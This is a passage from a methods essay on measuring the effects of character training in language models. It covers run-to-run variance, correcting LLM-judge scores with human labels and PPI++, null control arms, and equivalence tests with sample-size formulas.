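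Some training is much more repeatable. *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation*, which includes tasks such as recognising offensive tweets, reports variation between seeds of only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models with three seeds and measured 32 biases in decision-making, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one.

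Nobody seems to have published how much a character trait varies between training runs, so researchers have to estimate it themselves. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points and each run is scored on 1,000 answers, they would need about five runs per arm to detect a 10-point difference with reasonable confidence, and about thirteen to detect a 5-point difference. Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce these numbers, but only if the two arms' results tend to rise and fall together when they share a seed.

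Open Character Training has a partial advantage here because its introspection stage starts from the distilled model. Both arms share the random variation from the distillation run, so much of it cancels out when they are compared. The result applies mainly to that distilled model, but the pipeline covers eleven personas and three base models, which gives 33 pairs of arms. A claim that introspection helps on average can draw on all 33 pairs, but only one of them tests Llama with the loving persona.

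A paper can easily state what its error bars leave out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did one training run for each of 104 combinations of model and dataset, and it states that its intervals cover variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between training runs.

### Human labels and corrected judge scores

The most direct protection against a judge's unequal errors is to have people label answers from every arm, mixed together and without any sign of which arm each came from. This requires no assumption about the judge, but it does assume that people recognise the trait and aren't swayed by the same superficial features as the judge.

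The cost need not be prohibitive. Contreras paid raters $2.50 per session, or about 42 cents per rating before fees. At that price, three ratings for each of 385 answers per arm would cost about $960. Every further trait, arm and training run raises the cost.

Researchers can also use a smaller number of human labels to correct the judge's scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing:

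corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

They estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and their interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 labels 30% of a very large set of answers positive, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

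The method treats the human labels as correct. If the judge's error rates also depend only on whether an answer is gentle, one labelled sample can be used to correct every arm, even if the arms differ in how often they are gentle. This second condition doesn't hold in the illustration with longer answers. Correcting both arms with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 gives 50% for the reduced arm and 58.3% for the full pipeline, so the false effect grows from 5 points to 8.3. Using the full-pipeline arm's own specificity of 0.7 gives it the correct score of 50%.

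The biology questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* show the same problem. A shared correction moved Mistral Large's estimate from −12.7 points to −33.0, further from the true +4.8. Separate corrections for the two models gave −0.2, but the interval ran from −63.5 to 52.8.

Once people have labelled answers from each arm, this correction may not be worth making. In the illustration, 200 human labels per arm would give the corrected difference a standard error of about 7.7 points, even with unlimited judge labels. Comparing the human labels directly would give a standard error of 5.0 points.

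A method called PPI++ combines the two sources more efficiently. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only for an adjustment:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all answers − judge's share in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge agrees with people, and approaches zero if the judge is useless. With separate samples from both arms, PPI++ would reduce the standard error in the illustration to about 4.2 points, about the same reduction as adding 90 human labels per arm.

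On the biology questions, PPI++ at least got the direction right, but its estimates were 13 to 15 points when the true value was 4.8, and three of its four intervals missed that value. When a judge is this inaccurate, no correction is a good substitute for more human labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same correction for both models, but a shared correction can still mislead when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and neither judge's J differed clearly between them. Yet the raw scores put Gemma about 4 points behind, and the shared correction widened the gap. Every interval for the gap excluded zero.

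Corrections can also hide real effects. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of reducing errors. Using 100 human labels alone kept the false-positive rate at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers pooled human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections lowered false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Missed effects may matter more to a researcher deciding whether to drop a training stage than to one announcing a new discovery.

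### Null arms

A null arm goes through the same evaluation as the others, but the effect under study is absent by design. Any difference it shows must come from something else. Different null comparisons expose different errors:

| Null comparison | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of one model's answers | Error bars that are too short for the noise in answers and ratings | Judge bias and variation between runs |
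| The same recipe with new seeds | Variation between training runs | Judge bias towards a style that only the real intervention produces |
| The same amount of training without the content of interest | Effects of additional training in general | Judge bias towards a style specific to that content |

Comparing two halves takes almost no extra effort, while the other two require more training. One null run is useful as a warning, but estimating how large differences usually are when there is no real effect requires several.

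Fraser and colleagues used the third kind of comparison to find out why harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in their training data, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one they trained on answers written by people, so the new content mattered more than the process of fine-tuning.

A null arm for the introspection stage could likewise use the distilled model's own writing, with the same number of replies and conversations, all on ordinary topics.

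Researchers can also compare an addition to the judge's prompt with a null version of it. Zhang and Yang gave old and new judges the same facts about each proposal to see whether this would bring their scores closer together. As the null version, they used irrelevant facts in the same format. They found no clear effect of the content and attributed the small change they saw to the format.

### Showing that a component has no effect

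Researchers need an equivalence test, not just a non-significant difference, to claim that a training stage has no effect. This tests whether the difference is smaller than a margin they set beforehand.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below the negative margin and one to rule out a difference above the positive margin. At the 5% level, the result counts as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. With 400 human-labelled answers per arm and an observed difference of 1 point, that interval would run from about −4.8 to 6.8. The result would not count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, although an ordinary test would also find no significant difference.

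Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and gives this formula for the number of test questions when both models answer the same ones:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / margin)²,

where d is the share of questions on which only one of the models is right. Two compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions and disagreed in this way on 17.7% of them. For a margin of 2 points, the formula requires 2,730 questions.

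Singh intends 2,730 questions to give an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, but the chance is only 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,780 questions. With either value, halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

Showing equivalence within a margin of 5 points on the gentle and not-gentle labels would require about 1,700 human-labelled answers per arm. An imperfect judge shrinks differences, which makes equivalence too easy to show. With a J of 0.6, a 5-point margin on the judge's scale allows a true difference of up to 8.3 points. To keep the true margin at 5 points, the researcher would have to use a 3-point margin on the judge's scale and about 4,750 answers per arm, and would still have to assume that the judge's error rates are the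 same in both arms.

These numbers are enough only for a claim about two particular models. A claim about the recipes with a 5-point margin would need about fourteen runs per arm, given the earlier standard deviation of 4 points between runs and 1,000 answers per run.

The margin should reflect the smallest difference that would matter. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) bases its margin on a processing step that had improved the quality of a text collection by at least 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If the same proportional gain carried over to question answering, accuracy would rise by 0.18/4, or 4.5 percentage points. The researchers registered this figure as their margin before running the experiment, because choosing it afterwards would have let them reach whichever conclusion they preferred.

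Character traits rarely offer such a natural conversion. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For the 1-point difference with 400 labels per arm, that margin would be 6.8 points. Readers can then decide whether a change of that size would matter to them.

Even a convincing equivalence result concerns only the average. The two compressed Qwen models had nearly the same accuracy because about 9% of the questions changed from right to wrong and about 9% changed from wrong to right. Two arms could likewise be gentle equally often, but in response to different requests. Researchers can look for this by comparing the arms prompt by prompt. Random variation will also produce some such differences, so they should compare two sets of answers from the same arm as well.
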